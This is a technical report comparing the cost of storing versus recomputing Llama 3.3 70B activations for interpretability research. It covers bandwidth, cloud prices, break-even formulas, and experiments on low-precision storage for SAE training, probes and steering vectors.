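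If the training GPU is in the same server, the data can travel over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. The model already uses this link heavily. In the ring all-reduce that Kundu and colleagues describe, each of eight GPUs sends 1.75 times the size of the vector, twice per layer. At 22,400 tokens per second, each GPU sends about 103 GB/s, more than three times the rate needed to save all the layers in bf16.

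### Why generation needs less bandwidth

All these rates are for prefill. During generation, each step produces one token per text and requires the GPU to read all the weights from its memory. The maximum speed for each text is therefore the memory bandwidth divided by the size of the weights. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) calculates about 145 tokens per second for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100, from 2,039 GB/s of bandwidth and 14 GB of weights. For Llama 3.3 70B in bf16 on eight H100s, 26,800 GB/s of bandwidth and 141 GB of weights give 190 tokens per second. Actual speeds are lower because the GPUs also have to read the key-value cache and exchange partial sums. NVIDIA measured 51 tokens per second for this model on one H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory.

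At 190 tokens per second, writing the residual stream at all 80 layers in bf16 requires 0.25 GB/s, and writing the activations at every site requires 4.2 GB/s. NVIDIA's lowest write target for shared storage would be enough for the residual stream, and its best target would be enough for every site.

Generating many texts at once narrows the speed gap between generation and prefill. The GPU reads the weights once for the whole batch, so doubling the batch nearly doubles the output, as *PrefillOnly* (2025) explains. Batching does little for prefill, which is limited by arithmetic. Generation remains slower even in large batches. In NVIDIA's tests on the B200, a GPU processed about 12,300 tokens per second, input and output combined, when requests had 8,192 tokens of input and 1,024 of output, but only about 3,600 when the two lengths were swapped.

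Saving activations during generation writes the same number of bytes as saving them during a prefill, but over a longer time, so it needs less bandwidth. A researcher who keeps only the generated text and recomputes the activations with a prefill needs the full prefill bandwidth.

### Reading activations back

The speed at which a program reads stored activations depends on the experiment rather than the language model. Suppose a program trains an SAE on one bf16 layer, with 4,096 tokens per step and 10 steps per second. It reads

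4,096 × 10 × 16,384 bytes = 0.67 GB/s

This is nearly twice the rate at which eight H100s produce the data, but only a sixth of NVIDIA's lowest read target for one server. It is similar to the 500 MB/s that He and colleagues estimated for their SAEs on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, whose vectors are half as wide.

One H100 can train an SAE of this size at about ten steps per second at most. An SAE with 131,072 features has 2.1 billion weights, and training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. At 40,960 tokens per second, that is 5.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 53% of the chip's bf16 peak. With a million features, the same GPU could process only an eighth as many tokens per second and would read 84 MB/s. Software that skips the zeros in the SAE's feature vector can go faster. Larger SAEs therefore need less storage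 bandwidth, unless several GPUs share the training or several SAEs are trained from the same store at once.

A cross-layer transcoder needs 160 vectors per token, so at the same 40,960 tokens per second it would have to read 107 GB/s. That is far above the best read target and more than a single PCIe connection can carry. In practice, the transcoder's own computation would limit it to a much lower rate.

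File layout also matters. If a program picks tokens at random from the whole store, 0.67 GB/s means about 41,000 separate 16 kB reads per second, which is much harder on most storage than reading data in order. Shuffling the vectors before writing them lets the program read them in order instead. Keeping each layer in its own file also helps. If a file holds all 80 layers for each token and the program loads complete records to get one layer, it has to read 54 GB/s to use 0.67 GB/s.

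### Sending activations to another site

Connections between institutions are often much slower than those inside a data centre. The table gives the time to send the activations of a billion tokens, assuming the connection runs at full speed throughout.

| What the researcher sends | Size | 1 Gb/s | 10 Gb/s | 100 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, bf16 | 16.4 TB | 36 hours | 3.6 hours | 22 minutes |
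| All 80 layers, bf16 | 1.31 PB | 121 days | 12 days | 29 hours |
| Text only | about 4 GB | 32 seconds | 3 seconds | under 1 second |

If the recipient has eight H100s, sending the text and recomputing the activations takes 12.4 hours, about a third of the time it takes to send one layer at 1 Gb/s. Sending one layer takes just as long as recomputing it at 2.9 Gb/s, the rate at which the GPUs produce that layer's data. If the recipient needs only the stream after layer 40, the model can stop halfway and finish in 6.2 hours, and the connection needs 5.9 Gb/s to send the data in that time. Sending all 80 layers in bf16 within 12.4 hours would require 235 Gb/s.

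## When storing is cheaper than recomputing: a cost calculation

A researcher who needs the same activations several times can pay for GPU time to recompute them each time, or compute them once and pay to store them. Which is cheaper depends mainly on how many passes the program makes over the data and how many layers' activations the researcher stores.

### The break-even formula

In this calculation, a pass is one run through the activations of the whole corpus. Training ten SAEs side by side on the same vectors takes one pass, while training them one after another takes ten.

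| Symbol | Meaning | Value for a million tokens, one layer in bf16 |
|---|---|---|
| n | number of passes | the unknown |
| F | cost of one forward pass over the corpus | $0.27 |
| S | size of the store | 16.4 GB |
| p | price of storage | $0.023 per GB per month |
| m | months the researcher keeps the store | 1 |
| R | cost of reading the whole store once | about $0 within one cloud region |

Recomputation costs n·F. Caching costs F + S·p·m + n·R, because the model still has to run once to fill the store. Caching is therefore cheaper when

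n·F > F + S·p·m + n·R

or, after moving the reading costs to the left and dividing,

n > (F + S·p·m) / (F − R)

The division works only if R is smaller than F. If reading the store costs as much as running the model, caching never pays. If reading is free, the condition becomes

n > 1 + S·p·m / F

The 1 is the forward pass that both methods need, and the fraction is the cost of storage expressed as a number of forward passes. F and S both grow in proportion to the number of tokens, so that number cancels out. The break-even point is therefore the same for a million tokens as for a billion, apart from volume discounts.

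### Prices in October 2026

At the estimated speed of 22,400 tokens per second on eight H100s, a million tokens take 0.099 GPU-hours. The price of a GPU-hour varies widely. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an index of actual rentals from specialised GPU clouds at $2.74 in mid-October 2026, and a median advertised rate of $3.53 across 36 listings. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists $5.97 for Amazon's Capacity Blocks, which customers reserve and pay for in advance. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) lists Google's on-demand price in July at about $11.06 and marketplace offers as low as $1.38.

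We assume a storage price of $0.023 per GB per month, close to what Amazon has long charged for standard object storage. At that price, storing one layer's activations for a million tokens in bf16 costs $0.38 a month, and storing the residual stream at all 80 layers costs $30.15.

The next table gives the break-even number of passes, n, for activations stored for one month. Storing them is cheaper when n is above this value.

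| Price per GPU-hour | F, per million tokens | One layer, bf16 | One layer, fp32 | All 80 layers, bf16 | All 80 layers, fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.74 (rental index) | $0.27 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 112 | 223 |
| $3.53 (median advertised) | $0.35 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 87 | 173 |
| $5.97 (Amazon, reserved) | $0.59 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 52 | 103 |
| $11.06 (Google, on demand) | $1.10 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 28 | 56 |

At the index price, storing one bf16 layer for a month is cheaper than recomputing it from the third pass onward. Storing all 80 layers is cheaper only after about 112 passes, which is more than most experiments need. The $5.97 row is probably the fairest comparison for a researcher who rents both GPUs and storage from Amazon, and in that row storing one layer is cheaper from the second pass.

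GPU prices have also moved quickly. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites an analysis by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that found H100 rental prices had risen 35% since January. If storage prices are unchanged, that increase reduces the storage term in the formula by about a quarter.

The least certain input is the model's speed. The estimate assumes that the GPUs reach 40% of their peak, but research code is often slower than the software that companies use to serve models. At 20% of peak, the cost of a forward pass doubles to $0.54. Caching then breaks even sooner, after 1.7 passes for one bf16 layer and 56 for all 80 layers.

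### How long to keep a store

A month is an arbitrary storage period. If the researcher finishes within a week, storing one bf16 layer breaks even at 1.3 passes, and storing all 80 layers breaks even at 27.

A running project often has to decide whether to keep a store that already exists. The model has already run, so the question is whether storing the data until its next use costs less than another forward pass. The two costs are equal after a period of

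F / (S·p)

For one bf16 layer at the index price, the break-even period is 0.72 months, or 22 days, so a stored layer is worth keeping if someone uses it at least every three weeks. For all 80 layers, it is about six and a half hours.

If nobody knows when the activations will next be needed, a reasonable rule is to delete them once storing them unused has cost as much as a new forward pass would. In the worst case, the researcher needs them just after deleting them and pays for both the storage and the forward pass, which is twice the cost of having deleted them at once.

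### Which layer, and how many tokens

The table assumes that recomputation runs the whole model. To get the stream after layer 40, the program can stop halfway, so each pass costs only about half of F with either method. The storage cost stays the same, so the break-even point rises from 2.4 to 3.8 passes for one bf16 layer and from 3.8 to 6.5 for fp32. Earlier layers are even cheaper to recompute. After layer 20, one bf16 layer kept for a month breaks even at 6.5 passes.

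The number of tokens the researcher keeps can matter more than any of this. Suppose a probe needs only the last token of each response, and the prompt and response together have 300 tokens. The model still has to process all 300, so the storage term shrinks by a factor of 300 while F stays the same. Storing even all 80 layers in bf16 then breaks even at 1.4 passes. For small probing experiments, recomputing makes sense only if the researcher wants different sites or tokens.

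Cross-layer transcoders, at the other extreme, use 160 vectors per token. In bf16 these take as much space as the residual stream at all 80 layers takes in fp32, so storing them breaks even with recomputing them at 223 passes.

### Charges for moving and reading data

Cloud companies generally don't charge for moving data between their own storage and GPUs in the same region. They often charge for moving it out, so a researcher who stores activations with one company and trains with another may have to pay for the transfer.

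Akamai's *Preisgestaltung für Cloud GPU*, a price list, gives $0.005 per GB for traffic beyond a customer's allowance, and the allowance is zero for most of its GPU plans. Reading one bf16 layer for a million tokens would then cost $0.08 per pass. In the formula,

n > (0.27 + 0.38) / (0.27 − 0.08) ≈ 3.4

so caching pays from the fourth pass instead of the third. For all 80 layers, each read costs $6.55, about 24 times as much as running the model again, and caching never pays.

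Caching can save money only if the transfer price is below the level at which R equals F, which is 1.7 cents per GB for one layer in bf16 and 0.8 cents in fp32. The largest clouds have usually charged more than that for traffic to the internet. Moving the data once and keeping a copy next to the training GPU avoids paying the transfer charge on every pass. At Akamai's rate, one layer would then break even at 2.7 passes.

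Storage companies may also charge for each request. At an illustrative $0.40 per million requests, fetching every 16 kB vector separately costs $0.40 in request fees per pass over a million tokens, more than the forward pass costs. Reading the same data in 1 GB files takes 17 requests, so the fees are almost zero.

### Operations per stored byte

Much of the result depends only on the shape of the model. A forward pass takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of weights, and one layer's vector takes width × bytes per number. Storing a byte therefore saves

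operations per stored byte = 2N / (width × bytes per number)

For Llama 3.3 70B in bf16, that is 2 × 70.55 billion ÷ (8,192 × 2), or about 8.6 million operations.

At $2.74 per GPU-hour and 40% of the H100's peak, storing one byte for a month costs as much as about 12 million operations. Storing one layer for a month therefore costs as much as 12 ÷ 8.6, or 1.4, forward passes, and adding the first pass gives the 2.4 in the table above. The figure of 12 million also applies to the other Llama 3.1 models if their GPUs are equally efficient.

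| Model | Operations per byte, one layer | Break-even, one layer for a month | Operations per byte, all layers | Break-even, all layers for a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0 million | 7.1 passes | 61,000 | 196 passes |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.6 million | 2.4 passes | 108,000 | 112 passes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 25 million | 1.5 passes | 196,000 | 62 passes |

For one layer, the number of operations needed to recompute each stored byte grows roughly with depth times width, so storing quickly becomes more favorable relative to recomputing as models get larger. This happens more slowly if the researcher stores every layer, because the depth cancels out and the ratio grows only with width.

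At these prices, an experimenter who trains SAEs on one layer and makes four passes should recompute the activations of an 8-billion-parameter model but cache those of a 70-billion-parameter model.

The trend applies to dense models, which use every weight to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, so N is the number of weights used per token. A model with the same width as Llama 3.3 70B that used 10 billion weights per token would do 1.2 million operations per stored byte, fewer than the 8B model, whatever its total number of weights.

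In *CacheGen*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) made an earlier estimate of this kind for companies that reuse the key-value caches of long documents. For an 8,500-token text in Llama-13B, several compressed versions of the cache took about 5 GB together, which they estimated would cost $0.05 a month to store on Amazon. Recomputing the cache cost at least $0.00085 each time, based on commercial services' input prices in January 2024. They concluded that storage would be cheaper if more than 150 requests a month reused the text.

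The paper's two prices give a break-even point of about 59 requests, rather than the stated 150. The storage price seems to be the problem, because $0.05 for 5 GB is only $0.01 per GB. At $0.023 per GB, storage would cost $0.115 and the break-even point would be 135, much closer to 150. The paper presents the calculation as a rough estimate, in an appendix that reviewers didn't check.

Either figure is far above the two or three passes for one layer of the 70B model, mainly because the compressed caches take 588 kB per token, so each stored byte saves only about 44,000 operations. The estimate is a poor guide for storing one layer, but it is of roughly the same order of magnitude as the result for storing all 80.

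### Rerunning only some of the layers

The smallest useful cache is the text itself. Storing a million tokens as 4-byte numbers costs about a hundredth of a cent a month. Recomputing the activations in effect means starting from this cache and running all 80 layers.

A compromise between storing only the text and storing all the activations is to save the residual stream at a single layer and run only the layers above it. An experiment by Qasim and colleagues illustrates why this works. They gave a 135-million-parameter model one question about the capital of Australia and another about the language spoken in France. At one layer, they replaced the second question's stream with the first's and let the model continue. It answered "Canberra" whichever of its 30 layers they used, and its next-token probabilities exactly matched those for the Australian question. The match was also exact at all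 24 layers of a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Llama 3.3 70B should behave the same way.

Starting from the residual stream after layer 40 instead of from the text saves half a forward pass, or $0.14 per million tokens at the index price, wherever the program stops. Storing that layer in bf16 costs $0.38 a month. Storage breaks even at 3.8 passes, the same as when the researcher wants only layer 40, but the researcher can also use the stored activations to compute every site in layers 41 to 80. Storing a later layer saves more computation on each pass but leaves fewer layers to study.

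A store like this also reduces the compute needed for steering experiments. To test a steering vector at layer 40, the researcher can add it to the saved residual stream and run only the upper half of the model.

The method has stricter requirements than SAE training. It needs the stream for every token, so the researcher can't discard a random 90% of the positions. The program also has to keep track of which document each vector came from and the order of the vectors within it. If it shuffles the vectors before writing them, it needs an index to regroup them by document and restore their order.

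Partial recomputation can greatly reduce the storage needed for a project that trains one SAE per layer, one layer after another. In a month-long project, for example, the researcher could store only the current layer's activations, compute the next layer's from them when needed, and then delete the old ones.

| Method | Forward passes in total | Storage for the month | Total per million tokens |
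|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute from the text, one pass per SAE | 40.5 | almost $0 | $11 |
| Recompute from the text, three passes per SAE | 121.5 | almost $0 | $33 |
| Store all 80 layers first, delete each after use | 1 | $15.26 | $15.50 |
| Store one layer and compute the next from it | 1 | at most $0.75 | $1.03 |

The first row has 40.5 passes because reaching layer 1 takes 1/80 of a pass, layer 2 takes 2/80, and so on. In the last row, the model runs through each layer once over the month, and the store never holds activations from more than two layers. The SAEs can make as many passes over the current layer's activations as they need without running the model again.

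The last method also needs very little GPU memory, because one layer's weights take only 1.7 GB in bf16. At 40% of its peak, a single H100 would process about 231,000 tokens per second through one layer. To keep up, it would have to read activations at 3.8 GB/s and write them at the same rate, which is just within the middle of NVIDIA's three performance targets for shared storage. Slower storage would leave the GPU waiting and raise the cost. The researcher also has to study the layers in order, and retraining an SAE after its layer's activations are gone means running the model from the text again.

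### Whether KV-Direct avoids the trade-off

Qasim and colleagues propose KV-Direct, a scheme that seems to do much better than any of this. It is meant for text generation, where the key-value cache fills up the GPU's memory. KV-Direct keeps the keys and values of recent tokens. For older tokens it keeps stream vectors instead, and recomputes the keys and values from them when needed. According to Qasim and colleagues, a single stream vector per token serves every layer, and recomputing the keys and values can be up to five times as fast as reading them from memory.

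If both claims were true of the same vector, they would be very useful to interpretability researchers. For Llama 3.3 70B, one vector of 16,384 bytes would replace a key-value cache of 327,680 bytes. Their formula for the arithmetic is

4 × key-value heads × width × head size

per token and layer. This gives 33.6 million operations per layer, or 2.7 billion for all 80, only 1.9% of a forward pass.

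The formula counts only the multiplications that turn a layer's residual stream into its keys and values, so it holds only if the program has saved the residual stream at every layer, which takes four times as much space as the key-value cache. If it has saved only one vector per token, the program must also run the layers in between. Neither version of the scheme therefore combines the low memory use with the small amount of computation.

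If a program stores only one vector per token, it can calculate the keys and values of every layer only from the vector that enters the first layer. That vector comes from a table lookup, so it contains no more information than the token's number. On Gemma 3 4B, the paper's main example, the vector takes 5,120 bytes, while the number fits in 4. The one-vector version of KV-Direct therefore amounts to storing the text in an unnecessarily large form and recomputing everything from it.

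The experiments fit this reading. The tests that reproduced keys and values exactly used each layer's own stream. The speed test, on an Apple M3 Max computer, compared the final multiplications with copying the finished keys and values, and left out the time needed to run the layers in between. According to the paper, the prototype recomputes everything and keeps no recent keys and values. Without a cache, the six models generated the same 30 tokens as with one but took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

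Gemma 3 4B is a poor example for another reason. The paper reports that KV-Direct reduced the model's peak memory for a 20-turn conversation from 103 MB to 42 MB. But the recomputation code didn't handle sliding-window layers, which make up 29 of the model's 34 layers. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a four-option multiple-choice test, fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, no better than guessing. Llama 3.3 70B has no sliding-window layers, so it should avoid this failure.

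### What rental prices leave out

Recomputing activations during training requires keeping all 141 GB of the model's bf16 weights in GPU memory throughout. Two 80 GB H100s can hold them but have only 19 GB left for everything else, so in practice the researcher needs more GPUs. For an SAE with 131,072 features, the fp32 weights, their gradients and the two running averages that a typical optimizer keeps take about 34 GB in total, which fits on one GPU.

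A small group can therefore rent a large machine for one day, save the activations, and do the rest of its work on a single GPU. For a billion tokens from one layer, computing and saving the activations takes 12.4 hours on eight H100s and costs $272 at the index price. Storing them in bf16 for a month costs $377. One H100 can train an SAE on about 41,000 tokens per second, so five passes take 34 hours and cost $93, bringing the total to $742.

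Recomputing on every pass uses the eight GPUs for 62 hours and costs $1,359, plus $170 for a ninth GPU to train the SAE. The ninth GPU would be idle almost half the time, because the model produces only 22,400 tokens per second. The group would also need all nine GPUs each time it wanted to try a different setting. But if all five passes were trials of settings chosen in advance, they could share one stream of activations. Caching is therefore most useful when the results of one run determine what to try next.

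The drives inside a rented server can hold the 16.4 TB at no extra charge. But keeping the server just for its drives costs $21.92 an hour, while object storage for the same data costs about 52 cents an hour. The data on these drives is usually lost when the rental ends, so the researcher should copy it out first.

If an organisation owns GPUs that would otherwise sit idle, another forward pass costs it little more than the electricity, so recomputing can be cheaper than storing even after many passes. If other projects are waiting for the GPUs, each pass delays them, and that delay may cost more than renting GPUs would. Spare disk space, in turn, makes storing cheaper.

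Caching also makes mistakes more expensive. A researcher who discovers after a week that the program saved activations from the wrong site has to restart the training and pay for another forward pass, which costs $272 in the billion-token example. Testing the whole process on a thousand documents beforehand, including comparing the stored vectors with freshly computed ones, costs less than a dollar.

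## Controlled experiments on storing activations at lower precision

The cost of storing activations falls in proportion to the bytes per number. If 4 bits per number were enough for Llama 3.3 70B, storing all 80 layers for a month would break even with recomputing them at about 29 passes instead of 112. For one layer, the break-even point would fall from 2.4 passes to 1.3. Whether 4 bits are enough depends on what the researcher does with the activations, and the most detailed experiments on this used models far smaller than Llama 3.3 70B.

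### What rounding does to a number

The gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers doubles each time the numbers double in size. Between 512 and 1,024, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 4 apart and neighbouring fp16 numbers are 0.5 apart, so an activation of 1,001.3 becomes 1,000 in bf16 and 1,001.5 in fp16. *Online Pseudo-average Shifting Attention(PASA) for Robust Low-precision LLM Inference* (2025) lists the precision as 0.39% for bf16 and 0.049% for fp16. These are the largest relative errors that rounding to each format can cause.

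The drawback of fp16 is that values much above 65,504 become infinity, and one infinite value in a batch can ruin the weights of an SAE in training. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, recorded the largest activations of 27 open models on the same 5,000 texts. Three of Google's Gemma models exceeded the fp16 limit, and Gemma 3 27B reached about 700,000. Qwen3.5 27B, which has the same number of parameters, stayed below 1,000, so a model's size is a poor guide to its largest activation. In 22 of the 24 models in the main comparison, the largest value was in the residual stream. *Jamba-1.5* (2024) describes a model in which some activations grew to 4 million during training, until the developers added a penalty that reduced them to 2,000 or 3,000.

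Overflow is still uncommon. In the tests for *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026), no value reached 1,024. But a program that saves in fp16 should check the largest value before writing.

Llama 3.3 70B normally runs in bf16, so bf16 is the obvious 16-bit format for storing its activations. The file is then an exact copy, and its values can't overflow unless they already did in the model. Saving in fp32 would double the file's size without adding information, but *How Small Can We Go?* (Yeung, 2026) reports that fp32 is the default for stored activations in SAELens, a popular library for training SAEs.

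### Two tests of a compressed store

Yeung's preprint is the main source of evidence on compressing activations for SAE training. Yeung ran GPT-2 small over 20 million tokens and saved the residual stream at layer 6 in a single fp32 master cache. The stream is 768 numbers wide, so the cache holds about 15 billion numbers. Yeung made every compressed version from this cache and kept the tokens in the same order, so the versions differ only in their rounding. A smaller set of experiments used layers 8 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B, with 10 million tokens and a bf16 forward pass.

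In the frozen-SAE test, Yeung trained an SAE on the fp32 cache, then ran it unchanged on both the original and the compressed activations. A feature counts as intact if its two sets of values correlate above 0.9 across tokens.

In the retraining test, Yeung trained a new SAE on the compressed cache and checked whether it had learned the original SAE's features. A feature counts as retained if its correlation with some feature of the new SAE is above 0.9 on 500,000 tokens that neither SAE trained on. The test covers only features active on more than 0.1% of tokens, which on GPT-2 is 4,860 of 12,288.

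Two control runs set a ceiling and a floor for the retraining results. Retraining on identical bytes with the same random seed reproduced the SAE exactly, so the ceiling is 100%. Training on the fp32 cache with a different seed, which changes the SAE's starting weights and the order of the data, retained only 23.0% of features. Yeung uses this figure as the floor. On Pythia, the floor was 15.7% at layer 8 and 18.4% at layer 16.

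The table gives the results for GPT-2.

| Stored format | Bytes per token | Mean correlation, frozen SAE | Features retained after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32, identical bytes | 3,072 | 1 | 100% |
| fp16 | 1,536 | 0.99997 | 60.6% |
| bf16 | 1,536 | 0.9998 | 55.6% |
| int8, standardized and rotated | 772 | 0.9992 | 53.8% |
| int8, one scale per token | 772 | 0.9963 | 46.6% |
| int4, standardized | 388 | 0.985 | 38.0% |
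| int4, 16 largest channels in fp16 | 412 | 0.982 | 37.6% |
| fp32, new random seed | 3,072 | – | 23.0% |
| int4, one scale per token | 388 | 0.840 | 15.6% |
| PCA, 256 dimensions | 512 | 0.810 | 7.8% |
| Random projection, 256 dimensions | 512 | 0.580 | 2.8% |

PCA keeps the 256 directions in which the activations vary most, and random projection keeps 256 random ones. Both take more space than int4 and do much worse, so reducing the number of dimensions is a bad way to save space for SAE training.

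With fp16, every feature was intact under the frozen SAE, but the retrained SAE kept only 60.6%. The frozen test ranks the formats in nearly the same order as retraining, but so does the plain distance between the original and compressed activations, which requires no SAE. The frozen test also can't predict how many features a new SAE will keep. A mean correlation of about 0.9992 corresponded to 54% of features kept on GPT-2 and 38% at layer 16 of Pythia.

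Reconstruction error is even less informative. The SAE left 13.55% of the variance unexplained after training on fp16 and 13.61% after training on int4 with 16 channels in fp16. A researcher who needs only an SAE that reconstructs activations well would lose almost nothing by training on the 4-bit file, although the SAE would learn a partly different set of features.

### Why one scale per token fails

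An outlier channel is a coordinate whose values are much larger than the rest on most tokens. Suppose one channel of a vector is always around 50 and the others lie between −2 and 2. If the outlier is 52 on a particular token, an int4 scale for the whole vector has to be 52 ÷ 7, or about 7.4. Values between −3.7 and 3.7 then round to zero, including those in all the other channels.

Standardizing avoids this. The program takes a sample of the cache and calculates each channel's mean and standard deviation. Before rounding, it replaces each value x with

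(x − mean of the channel) ÷ standard deviation of the channel

If the outlier channel has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 52 becomes 1. The largest number in the vector is now perhaps 3, which gives a scale of 0.43, so the other channels keep some of their detail. The program reverses the calculation when it reads the file.

On GPT-2, standardizing raised the share of retained features from 15.6% to 38.0% without making the activation vectors larger. The means and standard deviations are the same for every token, so for one layer of Llama 3.3 70B they would add 66 kB to the entire store. Each vector would take 4,100 bytes in int4, including a 4-byte scale, compared with 16,384 bytes in bf16.

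Some methods for running quantized models also rotate the vector, which spreads each value over all the coordinates. Yeung found that rotation made no detectable difference after standardizing (37.7% with rotation and 38.0% without). Keeping the 16 largest channels in fp16 worked about as well as standardizing but took slightly more space.

Without standardization, int4 did worse on the larger model. It retained 2.8% of features at layer 8 of Pythia and 0.8% at layer 16, far below the floors of 15.7% and 18.4%. Standardized and rotated int4 retained about 26% at both layers. (Yeung tested standardizing without rotation only on GPT-2.)

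Group scales, such as the one per 128 numbers assumed in the earlier size calculations, would also limit the damage, because an outlier would reduce the precision of only the 127 other numbers in its group. Yeung didn't test group scales or 8-bit floating point (FP8), so it isn't clear how they compare with standardizing.

### One changed value in a million

Surprisingly, even tiny changes to the cached activations changed many of the features the SAE learned. Yeung changed 15,335 of the 15 billion numbers in the GPT-2 cache, about one in a million, each by the smallest step that fp32 allows. The retrained SAE kept only 70.5% of the features. Changing just 77 numbers gave a similar result, 69.9%. Rounding every number to fp16, a change about 100 million times larger, lowered the figure only to 60.6%.

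The likely explanation is that SAE training amplifies small differences, especially early on. Yeung changed one batch of activations by about one part in ten million and left the rest of the training data unchanged. The finished SAE shared 64.7% of its features with the original when the altered batch came at the first step, and 99.9% when it came halfway through the 8,000 steps. Yeung used only one seed, and part of the effect may arise because the first batch also sets some of the SAE's starting values.

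Most of the features counted as missing had changed rather than disappeared. Lowering the threshold for a match to a correlation of 0.7 raises the share of features retained after changing one value in a million from 70.5% to 89.8%.

The 39% figure for fp16 is therefore not evidence that fp16 destroys that many features. An almost invisible change to the data lowers the share of features that stay the same by 29.5 percentage points, and changing only the seed lowers it by 77. The floor set by changing the seed is a more useful comparison. Researchers who would accept an SAE trained with any seed have little reason to reject one trained on compressed activations if the compression changes fewer features than a new seed does. Standardized int4 meets this condition, but int4 with one scale per token does not.

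This reasoning may be flawed, because differences between seeds average out if a researcher trains several SAEs, but compression might destroy the same features every time. Yeung checked this with the 774 features that reappeared in both of the other fp32 seeds. Int8 with standardization and rotation lost 0.13% of them in all three seeds, and int4 with the same treatment lost 0.90%. Int4 with one scale per token lost 24.2% in all three seeds, so training more SAEs wouldn't bring those features back.

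Yeung also removed 300 features one at a time from GPT-2's residual stream, then did the same with each feature's closest match in the retrained SAE. He compared how each removal changed the model's next-token probabilities. The effects were nearly the same for 38.7% of the features with standardized int4, 23.0% with a new seed, and 12.7% with int4 and one scale per token. These figures are close to those from the correlation test, which suggests the correlations measure something real about the features.

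### More training, and more text in the same space

Yeung's standard training run covered 33 million tokens, counting repeats. With ten times as much training, the floor, which is the agreement between different seeds, rose from 23.0% to 42.3%. Standardized and rotated int4 reached 46.3%, which is 1.09 times the floor, down from 1.6 times in the standard run. Int4 with one scale per token stayed at about 16%, so extra training didn't recover the information lost to rounding.

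This narrowing margin is a problem for anyone planning a large project, because int4 could fall below the floor if the floor keeps rising. Gao and colleagues trained on 40 billion tokens, more than 100 times Yeung's largest run of 328 million. Among the 774 features that different seeds reproduced best, however, the gap between 4 and 16 bits shrank with training. Standardized and rotated int4 retained 88.8% in the short run and 94.2% in the longest, while fp16 stayed at 95.7%.

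The type of SAE also matters. The results above all come from TopK SAEs. With JumpReLU SAEs, which learn an activation threshold for each feature, fp16 retained 26.4% and int4 with standardization and rotation retained 26.1%, compared with a floor of about 24%. These figures are too close together to rank the formats.

The space saved by int4 could be used to store activations from more text. Yeung compared SAEs trained on 20 million tokens stored in fp16 with SAEs trained on 79 million stored in standardized int4, which take up the same space. Both shared 32.6% of their features with reference SAEs trained on fresh text in fp32 with other seeds. At this amount of training, neither the fourfold increase in text nor the lower precision made a measurable difference.

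Smaller files didn't make training much faster. On an A100, the best int4 setup was only 1.09 times as fast as the best fp32 one, and int4 training was slower than fp32 when the CPU decoded the data. Int4 helps more when storage is slow, because the int4 run needed about 48 MB/s and the fp32 run 367 MB/s. Ordinary lossless compression shrank standardized int4 files further, from 388 to 304 bytes per token, but fp16 files only from 1,536 to 1,419.

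### Probes, steering vectors and finished SAEs

For running an existing SAE on stored activations, the frozen test is the relevant one, and the requirements are much looser. On GPT-2, fp16, standardized and rotated int4, and int4 with 16 channels in fp16 all left at least 99.9% of features intact. Int4 with one scale per token left 36.7% intact.

Yeung also trained linear probes on two standard classification tasks: whether a film review is positive (SST-2) and what a news article is about (AG News). The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a probe trained on fp32 activations, and the cosine similarity between the two probes' directions, where 1 means the same direction.

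| Format | Accuracy, reviews | Accuracy, news | Direction, reviews | Direction, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp16 | +0.1 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| int8, standardized and rotated | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| int4, standardized and rotated | +0.1 | 0.0 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| int4, 16 largest channels in fp16 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| int4, one scale per token | −6.1 | −5.5 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| PCA, 256 dimensions | −0.5 | −1.6 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

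For comparison, probes trained on different samples of the same fp32 data had similarities of about 0.8. Standardized and rotated int4 therefore changed the probes less than a new sample of examples would. With PCA, the film-review probe was almost as accurate as before, but its direction had changed completely. Checking only accuracy is therefore not enough if the researcher wants to add the direction to the model or compare it with other directions.

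For steering, Yeung calculated difference-in-means vectors from the compressed activations, added them to the model, and compared their effects with those of the fp32 vectors. Yeung measured the change in effect against the difference between vectors from two halves of the same fp32 data. With standardized and rotated int4, the change was about 5% of that difference. With int4 and one scale per token, it was 2.4 times the difference on the film reviews and 13.7 times on the news articles. This version probably failed because the format sets small values to zero every time, and averaging many examples cancels random rounding errors but can't restore those values.

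These results suggest that a standardized 4-bit store is good enough for many probing experiments. However, both tasks are easy, and a probe for deception may depend on a weaker signal. Small probing stores are also cheap enough that there is little reason to compress them.

### The precision of the forward pass

The forward pass introduces rounding errors before activations are stored. Yeung ran GPT-2 in bf16, stored the activations in fp32, and trained SAEs on them. Over three seeds, these SAEs shared 49.7% to 51.2% of their features with SAEs trained on activations from an fp32 forward pass. Running the model in fp32 and storing the activations in standardized and rotated int8 gave 51.6% to 53.8%. The bf16 forward pass gave slightly less overlap than int8 storage, but it ran 2.21 times as fast as the fp32 pass. With three times as much training, the difference in overlap was less than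 one percentage point, too small to distinguish from variation between seeds.

An fp32 forward pass would be hard to justify for Llama 3.3 70B, because the weights alone would take 282 GB. It makes more sense to treat the bf16 activations as the original and measure how much error further rounding adds. In Yeung's measurements, running the forward pass in bf16 changed the GPT-2 activations by 0.98%, and storing them in int8 after standardization and rotation changed them by 0.55%. Compression also saves less when the original is bf16, since int4 is four times smaller than bf16 and eight times smaller than fp32.

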